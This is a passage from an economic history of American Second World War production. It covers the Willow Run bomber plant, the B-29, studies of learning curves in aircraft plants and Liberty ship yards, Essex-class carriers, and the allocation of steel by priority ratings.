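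Officials disagreed about the main cause. In March 1943 Charles Wilson, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, told Roosevelt that the problem was management. He and his colleagues accused companies of ordering materials late, keeping poor track of their stocks and hoarding. The Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials, particularly aluminium in the shapes that aircraft makers needed. Neither side was neutral, because the Army Air Forces was speaking partly for its suppliers and the supply officials under Wilson were defending their own record. The aluminium shortage eased after the middle of 1943, when the government began rationing metals by programme, and output rose quickly in the same months, which gives some support to the Army's view.

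But managers were clearly scarce too. The top five airframe makers each had about 3,500 workers in late 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. Few men in the industry had run anything that size. Companies that opened branch plants a thousand miles away had to find a second set of managers, and some engineers left to start their own firms because their skills had become so valuable. One post-war study cited by the official historians concluded that the time needed to build management teams was among the main limits on the speed of expansion. Companies could hire managers from other industries, and the Army released some executives from military service, but these managers still needed time to learn the business and to work together.

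Production methods also had to change. Before the war, mechanics built a plane from the floor up in one place. By 1944, parts and large sections moved along assembly lines, where workers with little training each did a small part of the job. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour for each B-17 in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later. The industry produced 45 per cent more airframe weight in 1944 than in 1943, although its floor space shrank slightly during 1944.

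Assembly lines need a fixed design, but air forces at war keep asking for changes. Crews wanted more guns, armour and fuel, and a bomber for the Arctic needed different equipment from one for the desert. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze designs, and the Army hoped for a while that it could, but it settled on building a standard model and sending finished planes to separate modification centres. The first opened at Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. There were eventually 28, employing more than 45,000 people at the peak. This kept the lines moving but left a lot of work to do after a factory had counted a plane as finished, so factory delivery figures overstate how many planes were ready to fight and how soon. Many squadrons also lacked spare parts, because companies and the Army had both favoured complete aircraft, which counted towards the published goals. In the summer of 1941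 the Air Corps was taking apart about one in five of its new planes to keep others flying.

### Willow Run

Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford ran on farmland near Ypsilanti, about 30 miles west of Detroit, is the most severe example of the ramp-up problem. In May 1940 Henry Ford said he could build 1,000 planes a day of a standard design. The plant built 428 bombers in its best month.

| Date | Event | Months from February 1941 |
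|---|---|---|
| February 1941 | Ford has a letter of intent for 100 sets of B-24 parts a month | 0 |
| May 1941 | New bomber goal, after which planners treble the plant, to 150 sets and 200 complete planes a month | 3 |
| December 1941 | Pearl Harbor, with no planes delivered | 10 |
| September 1942 | First complete B-24 | 19 |
| September 1943 | Army officials suggest that the government take over the plant | 31 |
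| August 1944 | Peak of 428 planes in a month | 42 |

Willow Run's first plane came 19 months after the letter of intent, close to the industry average of 18 months from the start of construction, even though the plant was far larger than most and its planned size had tripled after the first agreement. Production then rose more slowly, taking 23 months from the first plane to reach its peak, while the average plant reached full operation in 13. The two measures differ a little, because a plant can be in full operation before its best month. But at 31 months, when the average plant was in full operation, officials of the Army's Materiel Command had lost confidence that Ford could meet its schedule and were proposing to remove the company from management of the plant.

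Ford's methods explain some of this. Charles Sorensen, its head of production, had visited Consolidated's factory in San Diego and later wrote that the workers there put a bomber together the way a tailor makes a suit. He wanted to build it like a car. Ford's engineers redrew many of Consolidated's plans, because a car-style line needed details on paper that the San Diego mechanics had known from experience. They then cut hard steel dies, which stamp out identical parts quickly over a long run but are expensive to alter. Most aircraft companies used softer, cheaper dies, which wore out sooner but were easier to replace.

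Steel dies would have suited a fixed design, but the B-24 kept changing. A change that a San Diego mechanic could make with hand tools might force Ford to scrap a die, cut a new one and adjust the fixtures around it. Ford therefore faced the drawbacks of its method before it saw the benefits. It delivered about 1,300 complete B-24s by the end of 1943, then 5,476 in 1944 and the first half of 1945.

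Ford also had trouble finding and keeping workers. Ypsilanti was a small town with few rooms to let, and Detroit was a long drive while the government was rationing tyres and petrol. Families lived in trailers and shacks. Federal dormitories opened only in early 1943, two years after the letter of intent, although the need for housing near such a large plant on farmland was foreseeable in 1941. Workers who tired of the journey could find other war jobs nearer home. The historian Maury Klein puts the share of workers quitting as high as 50 per cent a month, compared with an average of about 4 per cent across all aircraft plants. The 50 per cent figure can only describe the worst period, since no plant could have grown for long while losing half its workers every month.

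Turnover did more damage at Willow Run than one would guess from the raw numbers. Ford had designed the jobs for people with little training, which made replacements easier to find. But each new group still had to learn its jobs on a line where every station depended on the one before it. In 1943 Ford moved some parts work to its other factories and to outside firms, so it needed fewer workers on the site.

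The War Department put heavy pressure on Ford, but the government never took over the plant. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives that pressure some credit for the improvement that followed. It is hard to know how much the pressure helped, because output would probably have risen anyway. Ford had already made most of its dies by the autumn of 1943, the dormitories had opened, and parts were moving to other plants.

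In 1944 Willow Run produced 92.6 million pounds of airframes, more than any other plant in the country. In its best month it produced half as much, by weight, as the entire German airframe industry did in its peak month. The official historians conclude that the Army was right to pay for the experiment, given the shortage of aircraft capacity in 1940. Rival manufacturers thought they could have built the same bombers sooner and for less money, but nobody can test that claim, because it assumes that the older companies could have found more managers. Willow Run peaked in August 1944, when the Army was already cutting its aircraft programmes. It would have been more useful if it had reached half that rate a year earlier.

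### The B-29 and its engine

Ford was building a plane that another company had already designed and flown. The B-29 was a new design and took longer. In January 1940, the Air Corps asked manufacturers for a bomber with a longer range than the B-17, and Boeing began designing what became the B-29 in June. The first one flew in September 1942. The first production plane followed in July 1943 and the 500th in July 1944. B-29s flew their first combat mission, against Bangkok, in June 1944, almost four and a half years after the Air Corps first asked for the plane.

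Wright Aeronautical had been developing the B-29's engine, the 18-cylinder R-3350 of about 2,200 horsepower, since 1936. It overheated and caught fire. In February 1943 an engine fire brought down the second prototype in Seattle, killing Boeing's chief test pilot and everyone else on board. Engineers improved the cooling and the fuel system over the next two years, but crews were still losing engines to overheating when they went into combat. Seven years of development had not made the engine reliable, and wartime spending could not replace the thousands of flying hours needed to reveal its faults.

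The Army did not wait for those hours. In 1941, more than a year before the first flight, Boeing agreed to build a plant for the B-29 at Wichita, Kansas. Soon after Pearl Harbor, the government arranged a second large plant for Bell at Marietta, Georgia, and Dodge began building the $173 million engine plant in Chicago. If the Army had waited for the prototype to fly and its new plants had then taken the average time, the first production plane would have come out around March 1944, and the plants would have reached full output in the spring of 1945. Overlapping the stages saved at least eight months on the first plane, and probably more on later ones.

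As a result, the Army received unfinished aircraft. In early 1944 mechanics worked outdoors through the Kansas winter to make the planes fit to leave for India. A modification centre at Birmingham, Alabama, employed 8,000 to 9,000 people, most of them on B-29s. Each B-29 cost about $894,000 in 1943 and $509,000 in 1945, when it was still more than twice the price of a B-24. The Wright plant at Wood-Ridge, New Jersey, which also made the B-29's engine, was so short of skilled workers in 1943 that the Army released soldiers to work there, first for six months and then for a year.

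Urgency did shorten the time new designs needed. *The Production Record* lists twelve major Army combat planes with the dates on which design began and on which the Army accepted the 500th plane. Leaving out the B-17, which lack of money had delayed for years, the six planes begun before 1939 took about four and a quarter years on average. The five begun later took about three years, some 15 months or more than a quarter less, and the two groups contain a similar mix of fighters and bombers. The fastest was the P-51 fighter, which North American designed in 1940 for the British and which took two years. The B-29 was a much more difficult plane than the B-24 and took slightly longer, at four years, although it had far higher priority.

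Designers had started work on all twelve by January 1941, so the Army fought the war with planes begun before the United States entered it.

### Plants working near their limit

By 1943 most of the programme's problems were inside existing plants, and whether a busy plant could still speed up had become as important as how fast builders could add new ones. Economists have usually addressed that question with the learning curve, the fall in labour or cost per unit as more units are made. Boeing's Seattle plant, for example, halved its hours per B-17 in a year.

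*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) argues that the evidence for learning curves is flawed because the armed forces sent more orders to plants that were already efficient. A plant might have built many planes because it was efficient, but its experience would then seem to be the cause of its efficiency. Ilzetzki found signs of this in the wartime records. Production lines that had built more planes by a given month had already been more productive during the previous twelve months.

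He used the monthly reports that aircraft manufacturers had to file with the Army, covering 61 plants and 83 models. For each production line, the reports give the hours of labour in the last plane delivered that month, the plant's floor space and the number of people on each shift. To find changes in demand unrelated to a plant's own efficiency, he used changes in strategy. If the Army decided it needed more bombers, orders rose at every bomber plant, however well each was performing. So he predicted demand for each line from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers, fighters or trainers. He then compared lines with one another over time, removing fixed differences between them and anything that affected the whole industry in a given month.

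When demand for a production line's planes rose by 1 per cent, its output per hour of labour rose by about a third of a per cent within a year. The gain was similar when the measure included floor space as well as labour, so larger buildings do not explain it. The method assumes that planners did not choose between bombers and fighters according to which they expected to become cheaper to make. Wartime documents support this assumption, since they attribute such shifts to battle losses and changing campaigns.

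Ilzetzki measured how busy a plant was by comparing its hours with those it would work if it ran around the clock with every shift as full as on a Monday morning. The median plant peaked at 52 per cent of that maximum at the end of 1942, compared with about 35 per cent in peacetime. When orders increased, output per hour rose about 60 per cent more in plants that were above the median early in the war than in the others. Counting floor space as well as hours, the busier plants gained about twice as much as the others. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity. Managers who could not add another shift had more reason to reorganize the work, and the busy plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods. They also moved about 10 per cent of their hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, while less busy plants did not. Absenteeism rose less in plants where people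 were already working long weeks, which Ilzetzki links to managers' efforts to keep their workers.

This part of the study is less secure than the first, because nothing like a shift in strategy determined which plants were busy. Busy plants tended to be older, and although allowing for age did not weaken the result, they may have differed in other ways that the records do not show, such as having better managers. Ilzetzki also could not separate the effect of accumulated experience from that of producing more at the time, since the two moved together. The plants he calls constrained were using little more than half of their theoretical hours. They were short of workers and space on the main shifts, but most could have run more hours if they had found people to work nights. The figures here come from his working paper, and the published article, Ilzetzki (2024) in the *American Economic Review*,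 has the same main conclusion. Whether the whole wartime economy became more productive is a separate dispute.

Most of the contracts paid companies their costs plus a fixed fee, so they gained little from saving labour. That makes it more likely that they saved it because they could not otherwise fill their orders. But if output per hour rises by a third of a per cent for each extra per cent of orders, about two thirds of the extra production still has to come from more hours of work. The plants in the study also already had a building, tools and a design, whereas in December 1941 none of the new combat-aircraft plants had delivered a plane. Orders could not make the new plants more productive until they started delivering planes.

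## Cargo ships and warships

In the spring of 1941 the Maritime Commission, the federal agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, gave nine shipyards contracts for 312 cargo ships of a single design. The figure of 312 comes from *Relative Efficiency of Ship Yards Building Liberty Ships*, an undated wartime memorandum comparing the yards' progress. The ships became known as Liberty ships, and by the end of the war 16 yards had delivered about 2,700 of them. Like the new bomber plants, the yards were unfinished when the first orders arrived, but they reached high output sooner than the plants did. By the end of 1942 new ships were adding more tonnage each month than the Allies lost.

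### A ship chosen to suit idle factories

Britain ordered first, as it had with aircraft. German submarines, mines, planes and surface raiders sank more than 215 merchant ships in the last four months of 1939, and British yards were soon full. In September 1940 a British mission left for North America to buy 60 freighters, but found that the United States had too few free slipways, where hulls are assembled before launch. On 20 December it signed contracts for two new yards, in Richmond, California, and South Portland, Maine, and for 30 ships from each. Britain paid about $96 million in cash for the ships, according to *Workhorse of the Fleet* (Bourneuf, 1990).

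The design came from Sunderland in north-east England and was for a slow freighter with a 2,500-horsepower steam piston engine, of a type that American shipbuilders thought out of date. Emory Land, the retired admiral who chaired the Maritime Commission, did not want such ships for the United States. He remembered the surplus of poor ships from the First World War and preferred faster ones that would be useful for twenty years. On 18 November 1940 he warned that building more yards would bring waste and "great disappointments" on delivery dates.

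The estimates he gave the White House eleven days later were the best argument for the other side. He said builders could deliver the first ship of the simple type in 11 months and then 100 a year from 27 slipways. The first of the Commission's faster standard ships would take 15 months, with 50 a year to follow from 25 slipways, and each would cost about $850,000 more. The faster ships would also compete with the Navy for machinery, including turbines, which were already scarce. The simple ships used piston engines, which firms with idle capacity could make. The Ohio company that made them for the British ships had built very few marine engines since 1922, but it signed its contract in January 1941 and delivered the first engine on 7 July.

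Roosevelt announced a plan to build 200 simple ships on 3 January 1941, seven weeks after calling Land in to discuss the problem. The Commission based them on the British design.

American builders could not use the British drawings unchanged, because British yards made only about 30 per cent as many drawings as American yards and left the details to experienced workers. Draughtsmen had to expand 80 engine plans into about 550. Ford's engineers had the same trouble with the B-24, but the Liberty ship's design then changed much less than the bomber's, so the yards could keep using the tools and methods they had set up for it.

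### Assembling sections away from the slipway

A yard's output depends on how many slipways it has and how long each hull occupies one. Cutting a hull's time on the slipway from 90 days to 60 raises the number of ships that slipway can launch from four a year to six. The Liberty yards therefore did as much work as possible away from the slipways.

Steel plate entered a yard on its inland side. In the shops, workers cut it and welded it into small units, then joined these into sections weighing up to 45 tons. Cranes and rail cars carried the sections to the slipway, where larger cranes lifted them onto the hull. Workers had assembled about 80 per cent of the steel into sections before they laid the keel, the ship's spine. After the launch, painters, electricians and carpenters finished the ship at a dock, and the yard usually laid another keel on the slipway within a day.

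Shipbuilders had traditionally joined plates with rivets. New workers could learn welding faster than riveting, which took more skill, and in a shop they could turn the plates to suit a welding machine. Each Liberty ship had nearly 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding took about a third of the direct labour.

The economist Peter Thompson later found the yards' records in the National Archives. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, gives the number of days from keel-laying to delivery at the four largest yards:

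| Yard | First ship | Last ship | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Shipbuilding (Calship), Los Angeles | 273 | 48 | 31 |
| Richmond No. 2, California | 159 | 27 | 7 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield, Baltimore | 244 | 40 | 28 |
| Oregon Shipbuilding, Portland | 253 | 25 | 20 |

According to a later draft, Thompson (1999), the time to build a Liberty ship generally fell from more than six months for each yard's first ships to 30 days by late 1943, though Richmond No. 2's first ship took only a little over five months. The 30-day figure may be too low. Another post in the series that includes *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, gives an average of 41 or 42 days for ships delivered in the last third of 1943. The series draws on Frederic Lane's history of the programme. Either way, the time fell by more than three quarters.

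Counting from keel-laying understates how long a ship took to build, however, because so much of it already existed by then. Naval Gazing estimates that a typical Liberty ship took about 85 days in 1943: 35 in the shops, 40 on the slipway and 10 at the dock. Moving work into the shops shortened the time on the slipway, but partly by shifting work to a stage that the usual figures leave out. The real gain was that the shops could work on several ships at once, while the slipway held only one.

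The most famous Liberty ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, was an extreme case of fast construction. In November 1942 the Richmond No. 2 yard launched it four days, 15 hours and about 30 minutes after laying its keel. Workers finished it three days later, and it sailed with 10,000 tons of cargo a week after its keel was laid, according to *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*, a page by the museum ship SS John W. Brown.

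The *Peary*'s record left out the shop work, which was much more extensive than usual for this ship. If that work took only the normal 35 days, the ship took about six weeks to build. The yard also gave the job far more workers and equipment than it could have given to every hull. Thompson calls the effort a publicity stunt and notes that the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. The *Peary* is good evidence that a hull need not occupy a slipway for months, but it is very little evidence of how quickly the country could obtain a fleet.

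### One ship's time and the programme's lead time

Calship, which built 336 Liberty ships, shows the difference. Its yard did not exist when Roosevelt announced the programme.

| Date | Event | Months from announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 1941 | Roosevelt announces 200 ships | 0 |
| 10 January 1941 | Work starts on the Calship yard | 0 |
| March–May 1941 | Commission places contracts for 312 ships at nine yards | 2–4 |
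| 24 May 1941 | Calship lays its first keel | 5 |
| 27 February 1942 | Calship delivers its first ship | 14 |
| December 1942 | New ships exceed losses, and do so every month afterwards | 23 |
| 30 June 1943 | Calship delivers its fastest ship, built in 31 days | 30 |

The first ship took about nine months to build, but it was delivered 14 months after the decision because the yard had to be built first. The decision itself took little time, and builders were on the site before the Commission had signed most of the contracts.

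Part of the nine months was itself spent building the yard. Calship's prefabrication shops were not ready, so its first workers did much of the assembly on the slipway with whatever cranes had arrived. In January 1942 the yard laid its twentieth and twenty-first keels two weeks apart. The twentieth ship took 157 days and the twenty-first took 119. Thompson infers that the shops had by then become available to every slipway, about a year after work on the yard began. Howard Vickery, Land's deputy, similarly told Congress in 1942 that a new yard took about a year to get "really producing".

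Even if Calship had built its first ship in 31 days, it would have delivered the ship in late June 1941, eight months sooner than it did but still nearly six months after the announcement. It could not have built that fast then, because the 31-day ship depended on welding equipment and heavier cranes that the Commission did not approve until 1942.

After the first delivery, building took another nine months to overtake sinkings. One yard's first ships could not replace the losses, so many yards had to get past their first round of hulls. The losses were also growing. The Allies lost 6.4 million tons of merchant shipping, measured by carrying capacity, in the first half of 1942, when the Commission had planned to build 5 million in the whole year. In January it raised the target to 8 million tons, and in February Roosevelt asked for 9 million. By June the yards were delivering 67 ships a month,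 but the Allies were still losing slightly more than they built. Better defences against submarines later reduced the losses, so the result in December 1942 was not due to shipbuilding alone. Without them, the 23 months would have been longer.

The nine yards of 1941 were building the same ship under contracts signed within three months of each other, but their progress varied widely. *Relative Efficiency* measures progress by counting each unfinished ship as a fraction of a finished one. By that measure, one group of yards had completed 90 to 100 per cent of its first contracts when another had completed 54 to 71 per cent. South Portland was the slowest, and the next slowest were yards in New Orleans and Houston.

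Missing equipment probably explains some of South Portland's trouble. In January 1942 it had five of its seven planned cranes, and only three of them worked. Its workers were assembling two of the four ships on its slipways largely by hand welding. Thompson's comparison of seven yards suggests that equipment mattered more generally. The four with above-average output per worker had 41 tons of crane capacity per slipway, against 27 tons at the other three. But the Baltimore yard had the most machinery per slipway and still had below-average output per worker, so equipment was not the only difference.

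### Did the yards learn, or did they get better equipment?

In 1945 the economist Allan Searle found that each time a yard doubled the number of ships it had built, the labour for each ship fell by between 12 and 24 per cent. This pattern, called a learning curve, fits Calship well. Going from one ship to 336 means doubling a little more than eight times, so at Searle's rates the last ship should have needed between a tenth and a third of the labour of the first. Calship's first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours and its last took 475,000, a little over a quarter as many.

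Leonard Rapping strengthened the case in 1965 with data from 15 yards. After accounting for hours worked and the number of slipways, he found that a yard's output rose by 11 to 34 per cent with each doubling of its past production. Adjusting for the passage of time made no significant difference, which suggested that the yards' own experience mattered more than general technical progress. Many economists considered this unusually good evidence because the yards made thousands of copies of one ship, and Robert Lucas praised "the cleanness of the experiment."

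Thompson argued that the experiment was not clean. Every fifteen days, each yard had to send the Maritime Commission invoices for its spending on each ship. Thompson used the worksheets that auditors prepared from these invoices to collect the labour hours, dates and later hull fractures of each Calship vessel, along with monthly employment by shift and the sums the Commission had approved for buildings and equipment.

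Rapping measured equipment by the number of slipways, which hardly changed at any one yard. But Calship's first 14 slipways and their supporting shops accounted for only about a third of what the Commission spent there. Most of the rest paid for more shops, welding equipment and bigger cranes while the yard was already building ships. Spending and past output rose together so closely that a study without spending data would have attributed the effect of the spending to experience.

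In a 1997 draft, Thompson estimated what caused the fall in labour per ship at the Calship yard. Finishing the yard cut it by 45 per cent in the first year. By the end of the Liberty programme, added equipment had cut it by 70 per cent, while crowding more workers into the yard had raised it by 30 per cent. Lower quality accounted for no more than 3 per cent. On average about 5 per cent remained unexplained, and he concluded that this left no room for learning as a cause.

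That conclusion depends on two choices that favour it. He attributed all the improvement over the first 20 ships to the yard's completion, although new welders and foremen must also have been learning their jobs. And because his figures for equipment were rough, he estimated the stock partly from the date and the number of ships already built. That method works only if experience had no direct effect on a yard's labour needs, which is what he was trying to find out. His estimates also imply that 1 per cent more equipment reduced the labour for a ship by 1.6 per cent, which is large enough to suggest that the equipment figure also reflected something other than equipment.

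The published article, Thompson (2001), has the same title but makes a more careful claim, which is a fair reading of the evidence. Its summary states only that estimates of learning are sensitive to the new data on equipment and that part of the measured gain came from lower quality.

There is also a dispute over why the yards bought the equipment. Vickery told Congress that extra spending often came from "everybody thinking of something new they wanted", and he went from yard to yard passing on what worked elsewhere. If managers learned which cranes they needed by building ships, some of the gain from cranes was a gain from learning. Thompson answers that the large purchases at Calship followed new orders. On 16 January 1942, for example, the yard received a contract for 109 more ships and $2.8 million for equipment. The timing of the orders explains when the Commission paid, but not how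 managers knew what to buy.

British yards offer some support for the older view. They built a similar ship with 336,000 hours of direct labour, while the first American copies took about 600,000. The Richmond yard that built for Britain cut this to 375,000. Welding explains part of the gap, since the British mission found that it took more labour than riveting. But the British yards also had workers who had spent their lives building ships, which very likely helped. More equipment probably explains most of Calship's gain, and experience explains a smaller part that nobody has measured reliably.

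### Cracked hulls

On 16 January 1943 the day-old tanker *Schenectady* broke almost in two in calm water at its dock in Portland, Oregon. People heard the noise a mile away. Ten ships had already suffered serious fractures, but this one broke in full view of a large city.

By June 1946, 103 Liberty ships had suffered fractures that sank them or put them in danger, and another 291 had less serious ones. Together they made up about 15 per cent of the fleet. Of 306 standard ships built at Calship, 63 cracked, 19 of them seriously.

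Thompson compared ships that cracked with those that did not, controlling for length of service, keel-laying date and later design changes. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. For keels laid before May 1943, he estimated that the fall in direct labour per ship from 1.25 million hours to 350,000 raised the chance of a fracture within two and a half years from almost nothing to nearly a third. Design changes in spring 1943 reduced that chance to about a tenth.

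Hurried or dishonest work was partly to blame. Yards paid bonuses for speed, and a few welders filled joints with loose metal and covered it with a thin weld. A court in Baltimore convicted one of them, a minor, and sent him to a reformatory for eighteen months. The American Bureau of Shipping, which oversaw safety inspections, had also accepted some risk by telling inspectors and yards in early 1942 that early delivery mattered more than full durability.

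Carelessness was probably not the main cause, though. Machine welding, which became common in late 1942, cut labour but weakened some joints, so part of Thompson's link may come from the new method rather than haste. Naval Gazing mainly blames design flaws that let cracks start and run across the welded joints, with poor welding contributing. The large effect of the design changes supports this explanation.

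Building quickly was still worth the damage, at least in shipping capacity. Thompson assumed that a serious fracture took a ship out of service for two months and needed 150,000 hours of repair, and that a lesser one took a month and 50,000 hours. On those assumptions, the expected loss stayed below 3 per cent of the labour the first ship had needed. He did not count the lives of the crews. Only two Liberty ships sank after their hulls failed in heavy weather, according to Naval Gazing, while enemy action destroyed 196. Waiting for perfect welds in 1942 would have left the Allies with fewer ships in the worst year for losses.

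### Steel and the Higgins yard

As the yards got faster, they ran short of steel rather than slipways. The Commission had ordered more yards early in 1942, after Roosevelt asked for 15 million tons of ships to be built in 1943. The most ambitious was in New Orleans, where Andrew Higgins, who designed landing boats for the Army and Navy, planned to build Liberty ships on four moving assembly lines. He expected to produce 195 ships in 1943.

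By June 1942 existing yards were improving so quickly that they could meet the president's goals without Higgins. Late that month Roosevelt appeared to ask for another 3.4 million tons of shipping in 1943, or about 340 more Liberty ships at 10,000 tons each. Each hull took 3,425 tons of steel, four fifths of it plate, so the extra ships would have needed more than a million tons of steel, which was not available. After a dispute between the Commission, the Navy and the War Production Board, which was dividing steel among all the war programmes, the target for 1942 and 1943 stayed at 24 million tons.

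In July the Commission cancelled Higgins's contract. His yard was the furthest from completion, its cost estimates had risen repeatedly, and the Commission gave it only an even chance of working as promised. Higgins blamed north-eastern shipbuilders, who he said feared competition from him after the war. Senators and union leaders took up his case, and several congressional committees investigated, but the cancellation stood because of the evidence of a steel shortage.

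The cancellation probably reduced the country's output by few ships, if any. Higgins's 195 ships would have needed about 530,000 tons of plate, which the yard would have had to take from others that were already working well. The decision came late for such an urgent programme, because the Commission had started the yard only months before on the assumption that the number of slipways would limit production. Naval Gazing reports that shipbuilding met its goals for 1942 and 1943, while the country as a whole produced about 60 per cent of the war goods planned in February 1942.

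### Essex-class carriers

Construction of large warships did not speed up nearly as much. The Navy ordered three aircraft carriers of the new Essex class on 3 July 1940 and eight more on 9 September, after Congress voted to expand the fleet for two oceans. Each displaced about 27,000 tons and had turbines of 150,000 horsepower, sixty times the power of a Liberty ship's engine. The yard at Newport News, Virginia, built all the carriers in this table except *Lexington*.

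| Carrier | Ordered | Keel laid | Commissioned | Months from order to keel | Months from keel to commissioning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Essex* | 3 July 1940 | 28 April 1941 | 31 December 1942 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| *Lexington* | 9 September 1940 | 15 July 1941 | 17 February 1943 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| *Yorktown* | 3 July 1940 | 1 December 1941 | 15 April 1943 | 17 | 16 | 33 |
| *Hornet* | 9 September 1940 | 3 August 1942 | 29 November 1943 | 23 | 16 | 39 |
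| *Franklin* | 9 September 1940 | 7 December 1942 | 31 January 1944 | 27 | 14 | 41 |

Building times fell as the need for ships became more urgent. Newport News took 46 months to build the carrier *Enterprise* in the 1930s and 25 months to build an earlier *Hornet*, begun in the month Germany invaded Poland. *Essex* took 20 months and *Franklin* 14. The yard's fastest time in this table was still more than a year, compared with about a month for a Liberty ship. A carrier had armour, heavy machinery and hundreds of compartments to fit out after launching, and many of its parts came from the same few suppliers that served every other large warship.

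Later carriers waited longer for a slipway, though they took less time to build. Newport News laid *Hornet*'s keel three days after it launched *Essex*, which suggests that the later ships were waiting for the earlier ones to leave. *Hornet* and *Franklin* would have been built sooner if there had been more slipways of that size and the yards could have found enough skilled workers, steel and turbines. Opening other yards to carriers did not produce quick results. The Navy ordered *Bennington* from the New York Navy Yard eight days after Pearl Harbor and commissioned it 32 months later, in August 1944.

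There was less time to save on the first ship. Detailed drawings and orders for steel and machinery took up the ten months before *Essex*'s keel was laid. Adding *Franklin*'s 14 months of building gives 24 months, six fewer than *Essex* took. Even that estimate is optimistic, since suppliers had more than two years to prepare *Franklin*'s parts while it waited for a berth. *Essex* and *Yorktown* did not go into action until the end of August 1943, nearly 38 months after the Navy ordered them.

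To get aircraft carriers sooner, the Navy used hulls that other programmes had already started or could build quickly. Early in 1942 it began converting nine cruisers under construction into light carriers, and all nine entered service in 1943. It also used some of the merchant yards' spare capacity to build warships. Henry Kaiser's yard at Vancouver, Washington, delivered 50 small escort carriers between July 1943 and July 1944. They were useful for hunting submarines and supporting landings, but at about 19 knots they were too slow to sail with the Essex-class carriers.

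## Steel, copper and rubber

The steel shortage that ended Higgins's contract in July 1942 affected every war programme. By then Congress would pay for almost anything the armed services asked for, and the services had ordered more than the country could make. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of the government's official history of wartime administration, the new War Production Board added up their programmes for the year in January 1942 and got about $60 billion, but thought the economy could produce only about $40 billion. Industry produced about 10 per cent more than that, which still left more than a quarter of the programme undone.

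Orders piled up because every contract led to others. An officer who needed tanks gave a contract to any company that would take it. The company ordered steel, bearings and machinery, and its overloaded suppliers ordered more steel and machinery to expand. In the summer and autumn of 1942 scores of production lines, perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had not arrived. Manufacturers overstated their needs to get a larger share of materials, according to HistoryNet, a military history website, and Stimson compared the result to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone."

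Some metal was in the wrong place. Shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. Supply officers pressed companies to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. Gropman cites historians who found similar waste in the factory programme. The government paid for some plants that had no prospect of getting raw materials, and it converted locomotive works to tank production when the country needed locomotives more.

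### Priority ratings

Until 1943 the main tool for sharing out scarce goods was the priority rating. Ratings ran from A to C, each with ten steps, and a supplier had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. A company with a rated contract could pass the rating on to its own suppliers.

Suppose a mill can roll 1,000 tons of steel plate a month and has orders for 1,400 tons. The order for trucks arrived first and the order for escort ships last.

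| Order, by date received | Tons wanted | Rating | Tons delivered | Tons delivered if all three are A-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 600 | A-3 | 200 | 600 |
| Tanks | 400 | A-2 | 400 | 400 |
| Escort ships | 400 | A-1 | 400 | 0 |

The most urgent programme gets all its steel when its orders are rated above the rest, but it gets nothing when every order has the same rating, because the mill then fills orders by date. Officials can create a new grade above A-1 for the escort ships, but it works only until the officers buying tanks and trucks obtain it too.

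Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996) explain in *The Paradox of Planning* that an official who gave every contract an A-1 priority rating could not be blamed for a late delivery, and that contractors put the same rating on all their subcontracts. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added higher ones such as AA-1 and AAA, but the same problem returned at each new level. A maker of electrical equipment with too many AA-1 orders had to fill them by date, so the Navy might receive equipment for ships a year from launching while the Army waited for something it needed at once.

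Ratings also put no limit on quantities. They set only the order of deliveries, so total rated orders could exceed the supply however carefully the ratings were graded, and a company with a high rating could stockpile materials it did not yet need.

The board's first replacement was the Production Requirements Plan, which it tried out from December 1941 and made compulsory for about 10,000 large contractors in the autumn of 1942. Each company reported its orders and stocks, and officials in Washington decided how much of each material it could buy. The reports uncovered large excess stocks. But the board had too few staff to judge the needs of thousands of separate plants for a long list of materials. The Army and some large manufacturers called the plan unworkable.

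### The feasibility dispute

Neither system could work while the total was too large. Economists on the War Production Board's own staff pressed this point hardest. Robert Nathan, who chaired its Planning Committee, was an unlikely advocate of smaller goals. He had helped to get the Victory Program adopted, and Time's *Nelson's Brain Boys* called him an "all-out expansionist". Simon Kuznets, who had prepared the first official estimates of American national income in the 1930s, ran the committee's research. Stacy May, whose figures on raw materials had gone into the Victory Program, headed the board's statistical work.

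Supply officers started from the number of tanks or shells they wanted, while the economists started from what the whole economy could produce. They estimated the country's output from its labour force, subtracted what civilians needed, and treated the rest as the most that could go to war. Nathan presented an early version at the committee's first meeting, on 20 February 1942 (Civilian Production Administration, *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board*, 1946). By this estimate, the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of a national income of $105–110 billion, and $60 billion in 1943, nearly half of a national income of about $125 billion. Soldiers' pay and food would cost another $7 billion in 1942 and $10 billion in 1943.

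In December 1941 the plans for 1942 totaled $35 billion, which was within the limit. By February additions for Lend-Lease, ships and new factories had raised them to $47 billion. This is less than the board's January total of $60 billion, probably because the two counts covered different things. Donald Nelson, the board's chairman, decided to try for the higher goal anyway.

Over the rest of the year the Army repeatedly changed its supply programme for 1942:

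| Date | Army supply programme for 1942 |
|---|---|
| 1 February | $62 billion |
| 6 April | $45 billion |
| 29 May | $38 billion |
| 1 September | $40 billion |
| 12 November | $31 billion |

The February figure is larger than the January total for all the services, so either the plans were growing very quickly or officials were counting loosely. The November figure is about what the Army received that year, so by then the cuts mostly removed amounts that would not have arrived anyway. The Army could have avoided some of the year's stoppages by making the cuts in the spring.

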